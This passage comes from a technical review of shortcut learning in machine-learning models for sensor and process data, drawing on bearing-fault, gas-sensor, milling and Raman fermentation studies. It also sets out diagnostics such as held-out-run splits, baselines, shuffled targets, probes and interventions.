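Classification studies offer more direct comparisons. In earlier work on bearing faults, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 40% and 60% when researchers stopped putting recordings of the same bearing in both the training and test sets. But holding out bearings also leaves fewer for training, which could lower accuracy on its own. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* avoids this problem by keeping the trained network fixed and changing only the test recordings.

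The researchers used three public datasets. The Ottawa dataset covers 20 bearings, each recorded when healthy, with a weak fault and with a severe fault. They took 17 bearings from the Paderborn dataset, each in a single state of health, with 20 recordings at each of four combinations of speed and load. They took nine damaged bearings at four loads from the Case Western Reserve dataset, and trained each network on just three recordings, one for each type of fault.

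The next table gives results for networks that took the vibration's frequency spectrum as input. The score is the probability that a network ranks a recording with a given fault above one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Test recordings | Ottawa | Paderborn | Case Western Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused final part of the training recordings | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Repeat recordings of the same bearings at the same settings | Not available | 1.00 | Not available |
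| Same bearings at another setting or fault severity | 0.94 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| New bearings | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

On the Paderborn data, testing on a new setting lowered the score by 0.08, while testing on a new bearing lowered it by 0.39. Testing only on new settings therefore misses most of the drop. The researchers also examined 18 papers from 2025. Nine had split their data by operating condition, eight had split it at random, and one did not describe its split. All but one of the 18 reported scores of at least 97%.

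The gap is much smaller for Ottawa, probably because each bearing there appears both healthy and damaged. Recognising the bearing reveals which fault it may have but not whether the fault is present yet. Recording each bearing in both states is the classification counterpart of sweeping the target through its range in every run. In Paderborn, each bearing has the same label in every recording, so recognising the bearing is enough to predict the label. The test design also narrowed the Ottawa gap, because only the severe faults in its third row came from familiar bearings.

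In the Case Western Reserve data, the new bearings also had faults of a different size, so the drop from 1.00 to 0.64 reflects both changes. The internal features that one network weighted most heavily had similar values at every load for a bearing from the training data, but many of them had quite different values for other bearings with the same type of fault. The network had therefore learned features specific to its training bearings, although some of these may describe a bearing's particular damage rather than an unrelated signature.

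The choice of input also affected the gap. A damaged bearing produces a burst of vibration each time a rolling element passes the defect, and the envelope spectrum measures how often these bursts recur. With this input, the Paderborn score on new bearings rose from 0.61 to 0.77, while the score on familiar bearings at a new setting fell from 0.92 to 0.88. The two inputs performed equally well on held-out parts of the training recordings, so a within-run split would not have revealed the envelope spectrum's advantage on new bearings.

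A simulation in the same paper shows how such a split can favour the wrong model. Each of 48 simulated bearings had its own identity feature, and three weaker features indicated a fault. The fault features alone allow an accuracy of at most 90.3%. Logistic regression, a linear classifier, exceeded this limit on bearings from the training set, which was possible only by using the identity features. On new bearings, a small decision tree did better than logistic regression when the training set included at least four bearings.

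The study also varied the number of training bearings while holding the number of training samples constant. In all three datasets, the average score on new bearings rose with the number of training bearings. This agrees with the design-effect calculation in the theory section, where more windows from the same runs added almost nothing.

### Gas sensors over three years

Schaller, Kruse and colleagues (2025), in *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift*, compared random and time-ordered splits on gas-sensor recordings. Their dataset has 13,910 recordings of six gases, made over 36 months with 16 sensors and divided into ten batches in order of time. It also came from Vergara and colleagues, but it is not the one that Dennler and colleagues re-analysed.

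Ten-fold cross-validation splits the recordings at random into ten parts, trains a model on nine and tests it on the tenth, so every batch appears in training. For the ordered test, Schaller and colleagues trained on the first five batches and tested on the last five. They scored both tests with F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Classifier | F1, ten-fold cross-validation | F1, later batches |
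|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Support vector machine | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| Decision tree | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Ensemble designed by Vergara and colleagues to handle drift | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| AutoML-DC, the new method, which selects and combines models automatically | 0.99 | 0.76 |

Cross-validation hardly distinguishes the classifiers and ranks some of them in the wrong order. Logistic regression came last in cross-validation but did better than three of the other classifiers on later batches.

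Factors other than drift may also have lowered the scores. The first five batches contain 3,633 recordings, about a quarter of the total, whereas each cross-validation model was trained on nine-tenths. The gases were also unevenly represented. Training on 3,633 recordings drawn at random from all ten batches would show how much the smaller training set lowers the scores.

The classifiers may have achieved high cross-validation scores without using the batch as a shortcut. Each batch contains several gases, so recognising the batch does not identify the gas unless the experimenters also grouped the gases by time within a batch. It is more likely that the classifiers learned from recordings in every batch what each gas looks like at each stage of sensor ageing. That knowledge is legitimate and would be useful if engineers recalibrated the sensors regularly, but it is not available for a sensor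 that continues to age after training ends.

### Milling with four training tools

Accuracy can be high even when runs are kept apart. In *Data-driven tool wear prediction in milling*, Hirsch and Friedrich (2024) classified milling tools as usable or worn from a single acceleration sensor in the toolholder. They wore out five tools on one machine with the same settings and never divided a tool's data between training and validation. Their best network, ConvNeXt, used images of how the vibration's frequencies changed over time. It was 99.1% accurate after training on four tools and almost as accurate after training on three.

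The result is evidence that a network can learn from very few runs, but the task was easier than regression because a yes-or-no label is difficult to predict only near the moment it changes. Hirsch and Friedrich trained on four tools and used the only remaining one for validation, to choose which version of the network to report. The reported figure may therefore be slightly too high, for the same reason as the early scores on the silicon wafers. A machine operator set the labels by judgement, based partly on the sound of the cut.

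All five tools were used on the same machine, so this test could not show whether the network depended on that machine. Hirsch and Friedrich therefore tried the same networks on a second, less rigid machine. Accuracy fell, and no network was reliable for every tool, although at least one network recognised the wear in each. Networks trained on four tools did worse than those trained on fewer, and those trained on two did best. Training on more tools from the first machine had apparently made the networks more dependent on that machine. In the bearing experiments, training on more bearings helped because the test bearings, though new, ran on the same rig.

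The networks could not have used the first machine's identity as a run signature, because every training sample, worn or not, came from that machine. They must have learned a relation between wear and vibration that was partly specific to it. Hirsch and Friedrich found that wear changed the vibration mainly below 4,000 hertz on the first machine but also above 4,000 hertz on the second. A network could therefore have learned a real effect of wear on the first machine and still failed to detect wear on the second.

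### What a gap between the scores proves

A lower score on new runs proves that some of the model's accuracy does not carry over to them, but not that the model recognised runs and returned their typical targets. Several other causes can also lower the score, and each needs its own evidence.

| Possible cause of the gap | Example | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Less training data, or less variety in it | Gas sensors | The gap shrinks when both models train on equal amounts of data from equally many runs |
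| The target is harder to estimate in the new runs | Possibly the second milling machine | A model trained on some of the new runs also does poorly on others of the same kind |
| The relation between signal and target has changed | Ageing gas sensors | Estimates in a new run follow the target but with the wrong scale or offset |
| The model uses a run signature | Paderborn bearings, at least in part | Estimates change when the signature changes and the target does not |

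A changed relation and a run signature are the hardest to tell apart. Suppose an engineer trains a network on runs at 10, 20, 30 and 40 metres per second, then makes a new run that sweeps from 20 to 30. Remounting the sensor before the new run has made it 10% more sensitive. A network that responds to the flow will estimate 22 to 33 metres per second. Its mean error is 2.5 metres per second and its R² within that run is 0.24, but its estimates rise with every increase in speed. A network that relies on run signatures and matches the new run to the one at 20 metres per second will estimate 20 throughout, with a mean error of 5.

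Both networks could have been almost perfect on the original runs, so both have a large gap. Plotting the estimates against the true speed within the new run distinguishes them, as long as nothing else drifts along with the speed. This plot doesn't help if the target stays constant within each run, as it did for the silicon wafers and most of the wind-tunnel runs. The engineer would then have to remount the sensor and repeat a run at one of the original speeds. If the estimate changes even though the speed is the same, the network is sensitive to the mounting.

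Such a repeat also helps when a new run differs in its conditions as well as its signature. The drop in accuracy from a familiar run to a new run at the same settings measures the effect of changing runs, and any further drop at new settings measures the effect of changing conditions. The Paderborn dataset comes close to this design because it tests new settings separately from new bearings. But its bearings wore out naturally and developed different damage, so a new bearing differs in its damage as well as its signature.

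With few runs, the gap is uncertain. The Paderborn score on new bearings averaged 0.61 over 20 splits, with a standard deviation of 0.18. A researcher who tried only one split could easily have found a score near chance or near 0.8.

A small gap between within-run and held-out-run accuracy does not rule out a shortcut that works in every available run. For example, a model that only tracks the time since the last laboratory earthquake would pass any test on new earthquakes with the same cycle length. Researchers can expose such a shortcut only by changing the process that produces the data, as they have done for spectral regression across fermentation batches.

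## Fermentation models tested on a changed process

*Single compound data supplementation to enhance transferability of fermentation specific Raman spectroscopy* (Klaverdijk, Ottens and Klijn, 2025) describes regression models that were accurate on a held-out run but inaccurate when the process changed. The models were trained at Delft University of Technology on three yeast fermentations to estimate sugar, alcohol and cell mass from scattered laser light. Their relative errors were between 2% and 6% on a fourth fermentation of the same kind, and between 30% and 88% on a fermentation that received extra sugar.

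### From scattered light to a concentration

In Raman spectroscopy, a probe shines a laser into the fermenter. Most of the light scatters with its energy unchanged, but a small fraction exchanges energy with vibrating chemical bonds. The spectrum shows how much light returns at each energy shift, expressed as a wavenumber in cm⁻¹. Each compound has its own pattern of peaks, with heights proportional to its concentration. The spectrum of a mixture is roughly the sum of the spectra of its compounds, so peaks often overlap.

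Chemists usually convert spectra into concentrations with partial least squares (PLS). This method condenses the intensities at hundreds or thousands of wavenumbers into a few weighted sums, called latent variables, and fits a linear regression to them. In the first sum, the weight of each wavenumber is proportional to the covariance between its intensity and the target. Gradient descent that starts from zero weights, as in the linear model of the theory section, produces weights in the same proportions after its first step.

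PLS has no information about which peak belongs to which compound. If ethanol rises whenever glucose falls, PLS assigns a strong ethanol peak a large negative weight in the glucose model, just as it assigns a glucose peak a positive one.

### Why sugar, alcohol and cell mass change together

In an ordinary batch fermentation, the yeast starts with all its sugar and turns it into ethanol and new cells in nearly fixed proportions. In the Delft training batches, glucose fell from about 121 millimoles per litre (mM) to zero, while ethanol rose from zero to 173 mM and dry cell mass from 0.1 to 3.2 grams per litre (g/L). The correlation between any two of the three was above 0.98 in absolute value.

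Ethanol is therefore a nuisance variable for the glucose model, and more batches of the same kind would not break its correlation with glucose. Mammalian cell cultures have the same problem. Graf, Woodhams and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Data Generation for Raman Spectroscopy Calibrations in Multi-Parallel Mini Bioreactors*, note that nearly all the compounds measured in these cultures correlate with one another or with the culture's age.

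### Three ordinary batches and one with extra sugar

Klaverdijk and colleagues grew the yeast in one litre of medium, took samples every hour and matched each laboratory measurement with a one-minute spectrum. The three training batches gave 38 samples, and the unseen fourth batch gave 13. They fitted a separate PLS model with two latent variables for each target.

The changed process was a fed-batch fermentation. It began like the others, but the researchers added concentrated glucose three times, each time when a drop in carbon dioxide showed that the sugar had run out. The yeast strain, medium and reactor stayed the same, but the new feeding scheme produced combinations of sugar and alcohol that no ordinary batch contains.

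The table gives the root mean square error as a percentage of the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the test values. The last column shows the effect of a remedy described below.

| Target | Unseen ordinary batch | Fed-batch | Fed-batch, after adding single-compound spectra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 2.07% | 30.38% | 5.25% |
| Ethanol | 3.57% | 62.06% | 6.17% |
| Cell mass | 5.38% | 87.76% | 26.98% |

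This failure did not show up in the usual tests. Cross-validation that left out every seventh training sample in turn, a within-run split, gave errors of 1.83 mM for glucose, 4.34 mM for ethanol and 0.08 g/L for cell mass. The errors on the unseen batch were 1.46 mM, 4.36 mM and 0.11 g/L, so accuracy was almost the same within runs and on a held-out run. On the fed-batch, the relative errors correspond to about 18 mM, 87 mM and 3.2 g/L, or 12, 20 and roughly 30 times the errors on the unseen batch.

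The test on the unseen batch was weak evidence that the model detected cells, because the model could have scored as well by using ethanol alone. In the training data, ethanol alone explained 99.2% of the variation in cell mass. If the samples covered the range of cell mass evenly, a straight line predicting cell mass from ethanol would have an error of about 0.08 g/L, and the model's error was no lower than that.

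### An ethanol peak in the glucose model

To find out which cues the models used, Klaverdijk and colleagues compared each model's coefficients with the spectrum of its target compound measured alone. The glucose model had positive coefficients at glucose peaks, such as 517 and 1125 cm⁻¹, but it also had a negative coefficient at 879 cm⁻¹, where ethanol has a strong peak.

A glucose model can legitimately have negative coefficients where ethanol and glucose peaks overlap, because it has to subtract ethanol's contribution. But glucose and cell mass contribute little at 879 cm⁻¹, so Klaverdijk and colleagues conclude that the glucose model was predicting low glucose from high ethanol. The ethanol model also had negative coefficients at glucose peaks. The cell-mass model's coefficients looked much like the ethanol model's, which suggests that it estimated cell mass from the glucose consumed and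 the ethanol produced.

A simplified model shows why this leads to underestimates. In the training batches, glucose was roughly 121 − 0.7 × ethanol, with both in mM. Suppose a model averages the direct glucose signal with this indirect estimate:

½ × glucose + ½ × (121 − 0.7 × ethanol)

This rule is accurate throughout any ordinary batch. Suppose someone adds sugar at the end of the batch, when ethanol is at 173 mM, raising glucose to 100 mM. The rule gives about 50 mM. Later, with ethanol at 300 mM and glucose at 50 mM, it gives about −20 mM.

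The real glucose model erred in the same direction. It was accurate for the first fed-batch sample, which the researchers took just after adding the yeast, when conditions matched those of an ordinary batch. Later it underestimated glucose. The estimates of ethanol and cell mass also fell further below the true values with each addition of sugar.

The same cue could cause errors even if the feeding stayed the same. Klaverdijk and colleagues point out that a different starting amount of yeast, or ethanol carried over from the preliminary culture, would also disturb the estimates.

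### Extrapolation and the wrong cue

The fed-batch reached higher concentrations of ethanol and cell mass than any training batch, so extrapolation could explain part of the failure. Glucose is the best variable for distinguishing extrapolation from shortcut learning, because its error rose twelvefold even though its concentration stayed within the training range.

Most of the glucose model's error must have come from relying on the wrong cue, although the test spectra were also unfamiliar, with more ethanol and more cells than in training. When Klaverdijk and colleagues added spectra of glucose alone to the model's training data, the error fell from 30.38% to 5.25%, even though the added spectra included no examples of high ethanol or high cell mass.

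For ethanol and cell mass, the two causes are harder to separate, because the added spectra both broke the correlation and extended the range. Relying on the wrong cue can itself make extrapolation fail. A linear model that used only ethanol peaks would still be accurate at 300 mM if peak height stayed proportional to concentration. A model that took half its estimate from the drop in glucose concentration would give only about 236 mM, because glucose cannot fall below zero however much ethanol accumulates. Training on ordinary batches with more sugar would extend the range but leave the correlation in place, as Klaverdijk and colleagues also argue. Testing only on fed-batch samples with ethanol and cell mass within their training ranges would show how much error remains without extrapolation.

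### Adding spectra of single compounds

The added spectra came from the same reactor, with the same medium, stirring, aeration and temperature but no fermentation. The researchers raised glucose in steps to 247 mM and, separately, ethanol to 500 mM. For cell mass, they washed yeast from a finished batch and added it to fresh medium, up to about 4.8 g/L.

These spectra work because the shortcut produces large errors on them during training. For a sample with 20 mM of glucose and no ethanol, the averaging rule above gives about 70 mM. A model can fit such samples only by relying less on ethanol. In the retrained glucose model, the negative coefficient at 879 cm⁻¹ became smaller but did not disappear.

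The remedy was much less successful for cell mass, where the error fell only to 26.98%. The added samples did not reach the highest cell densities of the fed-batch. Adding more washed cells also raised the background of the spectrum, whereas more cells in a fermentation weakened the signal. Klaverdijk and colleagues could not explain this difference and know of no clear spectral marker for yeast cells that a model could use instead.

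The new cell-mass model was also worse on the ordinary batch, with an error of 8.32% compared with 5.38% for the old model. An engineer who compared the two models only on ordinary batches would choose the old one, which fails on the fed-batch. These comparisons use a single fed-batch run, so the percentages could differ in another.

### Spiking

In a related method called spiking, researchers add a known amount of a compound to break its correlation with other compounds. Adding it to the fermenter would alter the process, so they usually spike samples they have already removed.

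Umprecht, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid development of a transferable Raman model using high‐throughput cell culture*, used spiking to build a PLS model that works on more than one cell line. They grew two lines of hamster cells that produce different antibodies. Both lines release lactate and later consume it, but one switches around day 5 and the other around day 7. Each day, a robot mixed part of each reactor's sample with a random amount of purified antibody.

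The model, trained on three runs of the first cell line, had an error in antibody concentration of 0.266 g/L on another run of that line and 0.325 g/L on the second line, which is 22% higher. Besides spiking samples, the researchers varied the starting cell density, temperature and feeding to weaken the link between antibody concentration and time. They also compared models trained with and without spiked samples and found that transfer depended on how closely lactate followed the antibody in the training process.

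R² can exaggerate the benefit of spiking. Graf and colleagues spiked samples from 24 small reactors and cross-validated their models by leaving out whole reactors. For the nutrient glutamine, R² rose from 0.58 to 0.93, but the error also rose slightly, from 0.21 to 0.24 g/L. R² improved because spiking widened the range of concentrations from 1–2.5 to 1–6 g/L, which nearly tripled their standard deviation. All the reactors ran at the same time with the same cell line, so the result does not show whether spiking helped the model transfer to a changed process.

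Graf and colleagues also caution against trusting a very low error if the model is more accurate in a cell culture than in clean laboratory mixtures of the same compounds, because it is then probably using correlations within the process.

Spiking can also be done by calculation. In *Synthetic spectral libraries for Raman model calibration*, Hellequin, Borràs and colleagues (2025) measured the spectra of compounds in water at 14 concentrations, subtracted the spectrum of water and added the result to spectra from a cell culture. They could also simulate a lower concentration by subtracting part of a compound's spectrum.

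Hellequin and colleagues tested the method with raffinose, a sugar whose spectrum overlaps strongly with that of glucose. Their original PLS model, trained on 15 spectra with almost no raffinose, gave higher glucose estimates when they added raffinose. They warn that the usual test on another batch can hide such problems. The glucose error was 0.20 g/L after training on physically spiked samples and 0.27 g/L after training on calculated spectra. For raffinose, the calculated spectra gave the lower error, 0.19 g/L against 0.37 g/L.

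### Neural networks and correlated concentrations

All the models so far in this section are linear. A neural network can use the same cues and can also learn nonlinear relationships between compounds, so it has more ways to infer one concentration from another.

Neural networks are now more accurate than PLS on many Raman datasets. In *RamanBench* (2026), Koddenbrock, Lange and colleagues compared 28 models on 77 datasets, and PLS ranked 17th. The top-ranked models were neural networks pretrained on many artificial tables. But the benchmark trains each model on 80% of a dataset and tests it on the other 20%, so its ranking mainly reflects accuracy on data similar to the training data.

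In *Data Augmentation Scheme for Raman Spectra with Highly Correlated Annotations* (2024), Lange, Thiele and colleagues tried to remove the correlations between concentrations from a convolutional network's training data. For each small group of training spectra, their method draws new, independent target concentrations at random. It then finds the weights that combine the measured concentrations into the new ones, and combines the spectra using the same weights.

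In the yeast example, adding 0.7 times the first spectrum of a batch to 0.7 times the last gives a spectrum with both glucose and ethanol at 70% of their maximum, a combination that no ordinary batch contains. Mixing also multiplies the noise variance by the sum of the squared weights (the paper's formula omits the squares). Here the sum is 0.98, so the mixture is about as noisy as a real spectrum. Lange and colleagues discard mixtures that would be noisier than the originals.

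The method was tested on simulated fermentations of a bacterium that makes biodegradable plastic from canola oil or fructose. Each training fermentation used only one of the two feedstocks, while four of the six test sets used mixtures. The table gives mean squared errors on rescaled concentrations, averaged over the test sets of each type.

| Training data | Test sets with one food source | Test sets with mixtures |
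|---|---|---|
| Correlated concentrations | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Correlated, with augmentation but no noise filter | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Correlated, with augmentation and noise filter | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Independent concentrations from the start | 0.18 | 0.11 |

Augmentation with the filter halved the error, but the table does not show that it did so by removing a shortcut. Without augmentation, the network was no better on familiar food sources than on mixtures. The growth parameters of the simulation also differed between training and testing, which may have altered the correlations in all six test sets. Augmentation may instead have lowered the error by making the network less prone to overfitting.

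The method would also be harder to apply to real spectra. The simulated spectra contained only compounds with known concentrations, but real spectra also include water and many unmeasured compounds, whose signals the mixing would multiply too. The method cannot separate compounds that always keep the same ratio. In the yeast batches, ethanol and cell mass rise together from near zero, so almost any mixture with acceptable noise keeps them closely correlated.

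*Machine Learning and Deep Learning methods for predictive modelling from Raman spectra* (Rozov, 2020), a master's thesis at ETH Zurich, compares several kinds of neural network with simpler models, all trained on real cell-culture spectra and tested on whole batches. The simple models fitted small, uniform datasets well, while some of the deep networks did poorly. Every model had an unusually large glucose error on batch 199.

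Rozov could not tell whether a fault had corrupted that batch and treated such data as outliers. This was reasonable if the measurements were faulty, but if the process had changed, removing the batch would remove the evidence that the models failed on the changed process. Rozov also chose the models' settings with a within-run split, made by shuffling individual spectra, which could favour settings that exploit correlations within batches.

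### Transfer between cell-culture batches

*Learning From Limited Data and Feedback for Cell Culture Process Monitoring* (2025) is the broadest of these comparisons of transfer between real batches, but it includes no neural networks. Peng, Khuat and colleagues used 34 runs from the biotechnology company CSL that varied in cell line and nutrient medium. They trained PLS and three other types of model, including support vector regression, on one run at a time and tested them on every other run. Each model had fewer than 40 training samples.

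Models transferred best between runs that CSL had made in parallel with similar settings. For most measurements, a shared feed medium helped more than a shared starting medium. In a separate set of 100 simulated penicillin fermentations, models did significantly better on batches with the same control strategy as their training batch, although the simulated biology was the same throughout.

Sodium, potassium and calcium ions, three of the targets in the CSL data, are single atoms with no chemical bonds that could produce Raman peaks, so a model has to infer their concentrations from other changes in the spectrum. When Peng and colleagues trained on all runs but one and tested on the remaining run, the average R² was −4.8 for sodium, −0.4 for potassium and −0.6 for calcium. The indirect cues failed even within the same process, although R² is a harsh measure for concentrations that change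 only once or twice in a run.

Peng and colleagues then took models trained on all 34 runs and tested them on two further runs with a new cell line, feed medium and feeding strategy. The table gives the mean absolute error as a percentage of the target's range.

| Target | Held-out run among the 34 | New process, first run | New process, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 6.3% | 20.8% | 17.3% |
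| Lactate | 4.8% | 20.1% | 23.1% |

The errors rose about three- to fivefold. The held-out runs were an easy test because runs made in parallel with them often remained in the training data. Several changes at once and glucose levels well above those in the earlier runs made the new runs hard to predict. Unlike the Delft experiment, this comparison therefore cannot show whether the errors rose because the models used a wrong cue, because they had to extrapolate, or because the relation between spectrum and concentration had changed.

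Training on 34 runs did not make the models reliable on the new process. For glucose, two models trained on one earlier run had errors of 9% to 12% on the new process, lower than the model trained on all 34. The algorithms also differed, so the number of runs may not explain the result. For lactate, the models trained on one run did not have lower errors.

Training on more varied runs may help more. *Generic Chemometric Models for Metabolite Concentration Prediction Based on Raman Spectra* describes PLS models trained on batches from four industrial sites with different media. Their errors on a dilution series measured with another spectrometer were below 6% for glucose, lactate and glutamine, but 16% for glutamate.

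Predictions for the two new CSL runs improved most when the training data included samples from those runs. When Peng and colleagues retrained the 34-run models after each new laboratory measurement, the glucose errors fell to 7.2% and 6.5%, and the lactate errors to 3.5% and 4.4%. The retrained models had learned from earlier samples of the run they were tested on, so these scores apply only to plants that keep taking laboratory samples during each run.

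## Diagnostics and what each can detect

The test needed to expose a shortcut depends on the form of the signature. A constant offset can identify the run, drift can indicate elapsed time, and a nuisance variable can follow the target in every training run. The Delft fermentation models relied on a correlation present in every ordinary batch, so they passed a held-out-run test but failed when the process changed.

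### Baselines

The run-mean baseline predicts each run's mean target value for every window in that run, so it shows how well a model can score by recognizing the run without measuring the target. If the network's error on the same test windows is no lower, its score is not evidence that it learned anything beyond recognizing the run. This is probably true of the constant wind-tunnel runs.

The comparison is misleading when the target is constant within each run, because even a perfect sensor could not beat the baseline. When the target varies within runs, the engineer can subtract each run's mean target from its targets, and its mean estimate from its estimates, before computing R². A model that only recognises the run then scores zero. In the four-run example from the first section, a network with a root mean square error of 0.2 metres per second has an overall R² above 0.999, like the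 baseline, but its within-run R² is 0.52 if its errors average zero in each run. The maze study in the first section included a similar baseline.

For the elapsed-time baseline, the engineer trains a small model whose only input is the time since the run began, then trains another using only the calendar time of each window. The models should be able to fit curves, because a straight line cannot follow a flow speed that rises and then falls. If either model predicts as accurately as the network, the network may be inferring the time from its input and basing its predictions on that. Rouet-Leduc and colleagues used a simple baseline like this for their laboratory earthquakes.

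Cutting tools wear steadily, so a baseline that predicts wear from elapsed time alone can score well even when the network uses real signs of wear. Testing the network on a tool that wears at a different rate shows whether it relies on elapsed time or on those signs. If the tool wears twice as fast as the training tools, a network that relies on elapsed time will predict about half the true wear.

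Another baseline uses signal recorded before the target is present. Its accuracy should be no better than chance, but Dennler and colleagues could identify the gas from sensor readings taken before its release. They also checked the recording times and found that the wind speed, sensor temperature and distance from the source had changed in sequence instead of at random.

For a flow sensor, the engineer would record a few seconds before the pump starts and label them with the run's later speed. Training and testing on different parts of the same recordings shows whether the signature identifies the run. Testing on held-out runs shows whether the signature also varies with speed across runs. A poor score doesn't rule out a signature, because some signatures, such as a loss of sensitivity, appear only once there is flow to measure. Even a good score shows only that the shortcut was available,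 not that the network used it.

### Splits

Leave-one-run-out validation holds out each run in turn, while leave-one-condition-out validation holds out all runs made under the same condition together. If ten runs cover five flow speeds twice each, leaving out one run keeps the other run at that speed in the training data, but leaving out one condition removes both. Comparing the errors from the two procedures therefore separates the effect of a new run from that of a new speed.

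Splitting within runs is no substitute for holding out whole runs, even with gaps between training and test data. *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience* (Harris, 2020) simulated ten slowly drifting neurons over 200 trials and used linear regression to predict an unrelated behavioural measure that also drifted. The neurons seemed to improve the prediction in every simulation when test trials were chosen randomly, in 92% when they formed continuous blocks, and in 61% when they all came after the training trials.

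*Cross-Subject Modeling for Widefield Calcium Imaging via Atlas-Aligned Spatiotemporal Tokenization* (Hosseini, Erturk et al., 2026) reports a test of this kind on neural networks that estimated continuous measures of behaviour from images of brain activity in mice. The paper compares scores on mice that supplied training data for the final decoding step with scores on mice that supplied no training data at any step. The table gives results for one of the paper's two datasets.

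| Model | R², familiar mice | R², new mice |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, trained on one session | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Small neural network, trained on one session | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Linear regression on brain-region signals, many sessions | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| SBIND, a convolutional network, many sessions | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| WiCAT, the new model, many sessions | 0.51 | 0.33 |

The linear regression on brain-region signals had the lowest score on familiar mice but did better on new mice than both models trained on one session. The drops in score from familiar to new mice do not by themselves prove that the models recognised individual mice, since brains and behaviour also differ between mice.

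The spread across held-out runs matters as much as the average. Ten errors of 2 metres per second have the same mean as nine errors of 1 and one of 11, but in the second case the model failed on one run. The spread must also be calculated across different runs. Hosseini and colleagues calculated their standard errors for this dataset from 30 scores, apparently five retrainings on each of six sessions. Retraining on the same session gives little information about how the model will perform on the next mouse. If the retrainings gave nearly identical scores, the true standard errors would be about 2.2 times as large as reported.

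Even a model without a shortcut may do badly on the highest or lowest flow speed, where it has to extrapolate, so the engineer should report those errors separately.

### Retraining on shuffled run targets

Medical researchers have debated whether a model that scores higher on random splits than on splits that hold out whole people has learned to recognize individuals. When a classifier diagnoses disease from phone recordings, random splits put recordings from the same person in both the training and test data. Saeb and colleagues argued that the classifier then learns to identify people. Little and colleagues replied that holding out whole people can make a varied dataset harder to learn from, so the lower score might reflect underfitting.

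Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, devised a test that avoids this objection. They shuffled the diagnoses among people, giving all of one person's recordings the same new label, then retrained the classifier and tested it on other recordings of the same people. The new labels are unrelated to disease, so a score above chance must come from recognising individuals. The median score over many shuffles measures how much recognition alone can achieve. Comparing the score for the true labels with the shuffled scores tests whether the classifier also detects the disease. On data from a Parkinson's study, they found that recognition could contribute a great deal to the score.

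For regression, the engineer would swap the target averages of whole runs, retrain the network, and test it on other parts of the same runs. In diagnosis, a network cannot reproduce a random relabelling of eight people from true disease status alone, because that status divides them into only two groups. In regression, however, if each run has its own constant flow speed, the real vibration identifies the run. The network can then learn that the vibration at 10 metres per second now has the label 30, without using any nuisance variable. The test is therefore informative only if some runs share a speed and receive different labels.

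A network that succeeds on shuffled targets must be using the run signature, because nothing else predicts them. When the targets are true, a network can also learn from features that are related to the target itself. The test therefore measures how easily a network can learn the shortcut, not how much the network trained on true targets relies on it.

### Run-identity probes

A probe is a simple model trained to extract a particular piece of information. To probe the raw input, the engineer trains a classifier to identify the run from a window and tests it on windows from a separate part of each run. With ten equally long runs, guessing is right 10% of the time. To probe the network, the engineer freezes it, records the values in its last hidden layer for each window and trains a linear classifier on those values. As with shuffled targets, the engineer should compare runs with the same target,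 or the classifier may identify the run from the flow itself. *FactoryNet*, the robot dataset from the first section, used such classifiers on the raw signals.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, not that the network uses it. Suppose the last hidden layer holds two numbers, the flow signal and the sensor's offset, and the output is

1 × flow signal + 0 × offset

A probe can identify the run perfectly from the offset even when changing the offset has no effect on the estimate. The network may also be using the offset properly. If one channel measures flow plus offset and another measures the offset alone, the correct estimate is the difference between them, so a good network has to represent the offset.

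A failed linear probe is also inconclusive, because it can miss information that the network stores nonlinearly. Instead of using a probe, Hosseini and colleagues averaged WiCAT's internal values for each mouse and brain location and plotted the averages in two dimensions. The points grouped by location rather than by mouse. This is good evidence that the model represents anatomy consistently, but a classifier could still identify the mice from smaller differences within each group.

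Comparing probe results across several models can help show whether the models use the information the probe detects. Lab Manager reports that MIT researchers studying medical imaging models found that the models best at predicting patients' demographics also had the largest differences in diagnostic accuracy between demographic groups. This suggests that the models used demographic information for diagnosis, but some other property of the models could have caused both results.

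In *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information*, Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues (2022) tried to detect shortcuts without naming the nuisance variable. They trained networks to separate odd from even handwritten digits, after adding a white patch to every even digit in the training data. During training, they tracked how much information the network's internal representation kept about its input. This amount rose and then fell sharply, and the error on digits without patches increased from about that point.

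The signal was weaker when only some of the even digits had a patch, and the method requires an approximation that treats networks as infinitely wide. A fall in information does not identify the feature that the network kept, and a simple physical cue might also cause a fall. Run signatures are also less likely to be simple than a single patch.

### Interventions

Only changing the nuisance variable can show directly that the network uses it. The engineer alters the suspected nuisance while holding the target fixed and measures the change in the estimate. This can first be done in the data. For example, the engineer takes windows from a run at 10 metres per second, subtracts that run's average reading on each channel and adds the averages from a run at 30. A useful measure is

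change in the estimate / difference between the two runs' average targets

If the estimate moves from 10 to 28, the ratio is 18/20, or 0.9, so the network gets nearly all of the difference between the runs from the offset. A ratio of zero means that the change had no effect. Electrical interference is another possible run-specific signature. Smith and colleagues had to remove electromagnetic interference from their tile voltages. If any remains, its effect could be tested by adding a noise recording from one wind-tunnel run to the signals from another.

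Swapping a suspected signature between runs is a misleading test if the swap also alters the real signal. If a pressure sensor's average reading depends on the flow, for example, a sound model should respond when that average is swapped. The swap may also combine values that never occurred together, and a network's output on such inputs can be erratic. Remounting the sensor and repeating a run at the same speed avoids both problems.

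Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, applied interventions to classifiers that detect computer-generated speech. They call a nuisance variable a shortcut if it is associated with the label in the training data and the model's internal representation depends on it. To check the association, they compared properties of real and fake recordings. The amount of silence differed strongly between the two in the main training data, but hardly at all in a later test set from which the organisers had trimmed the silence.

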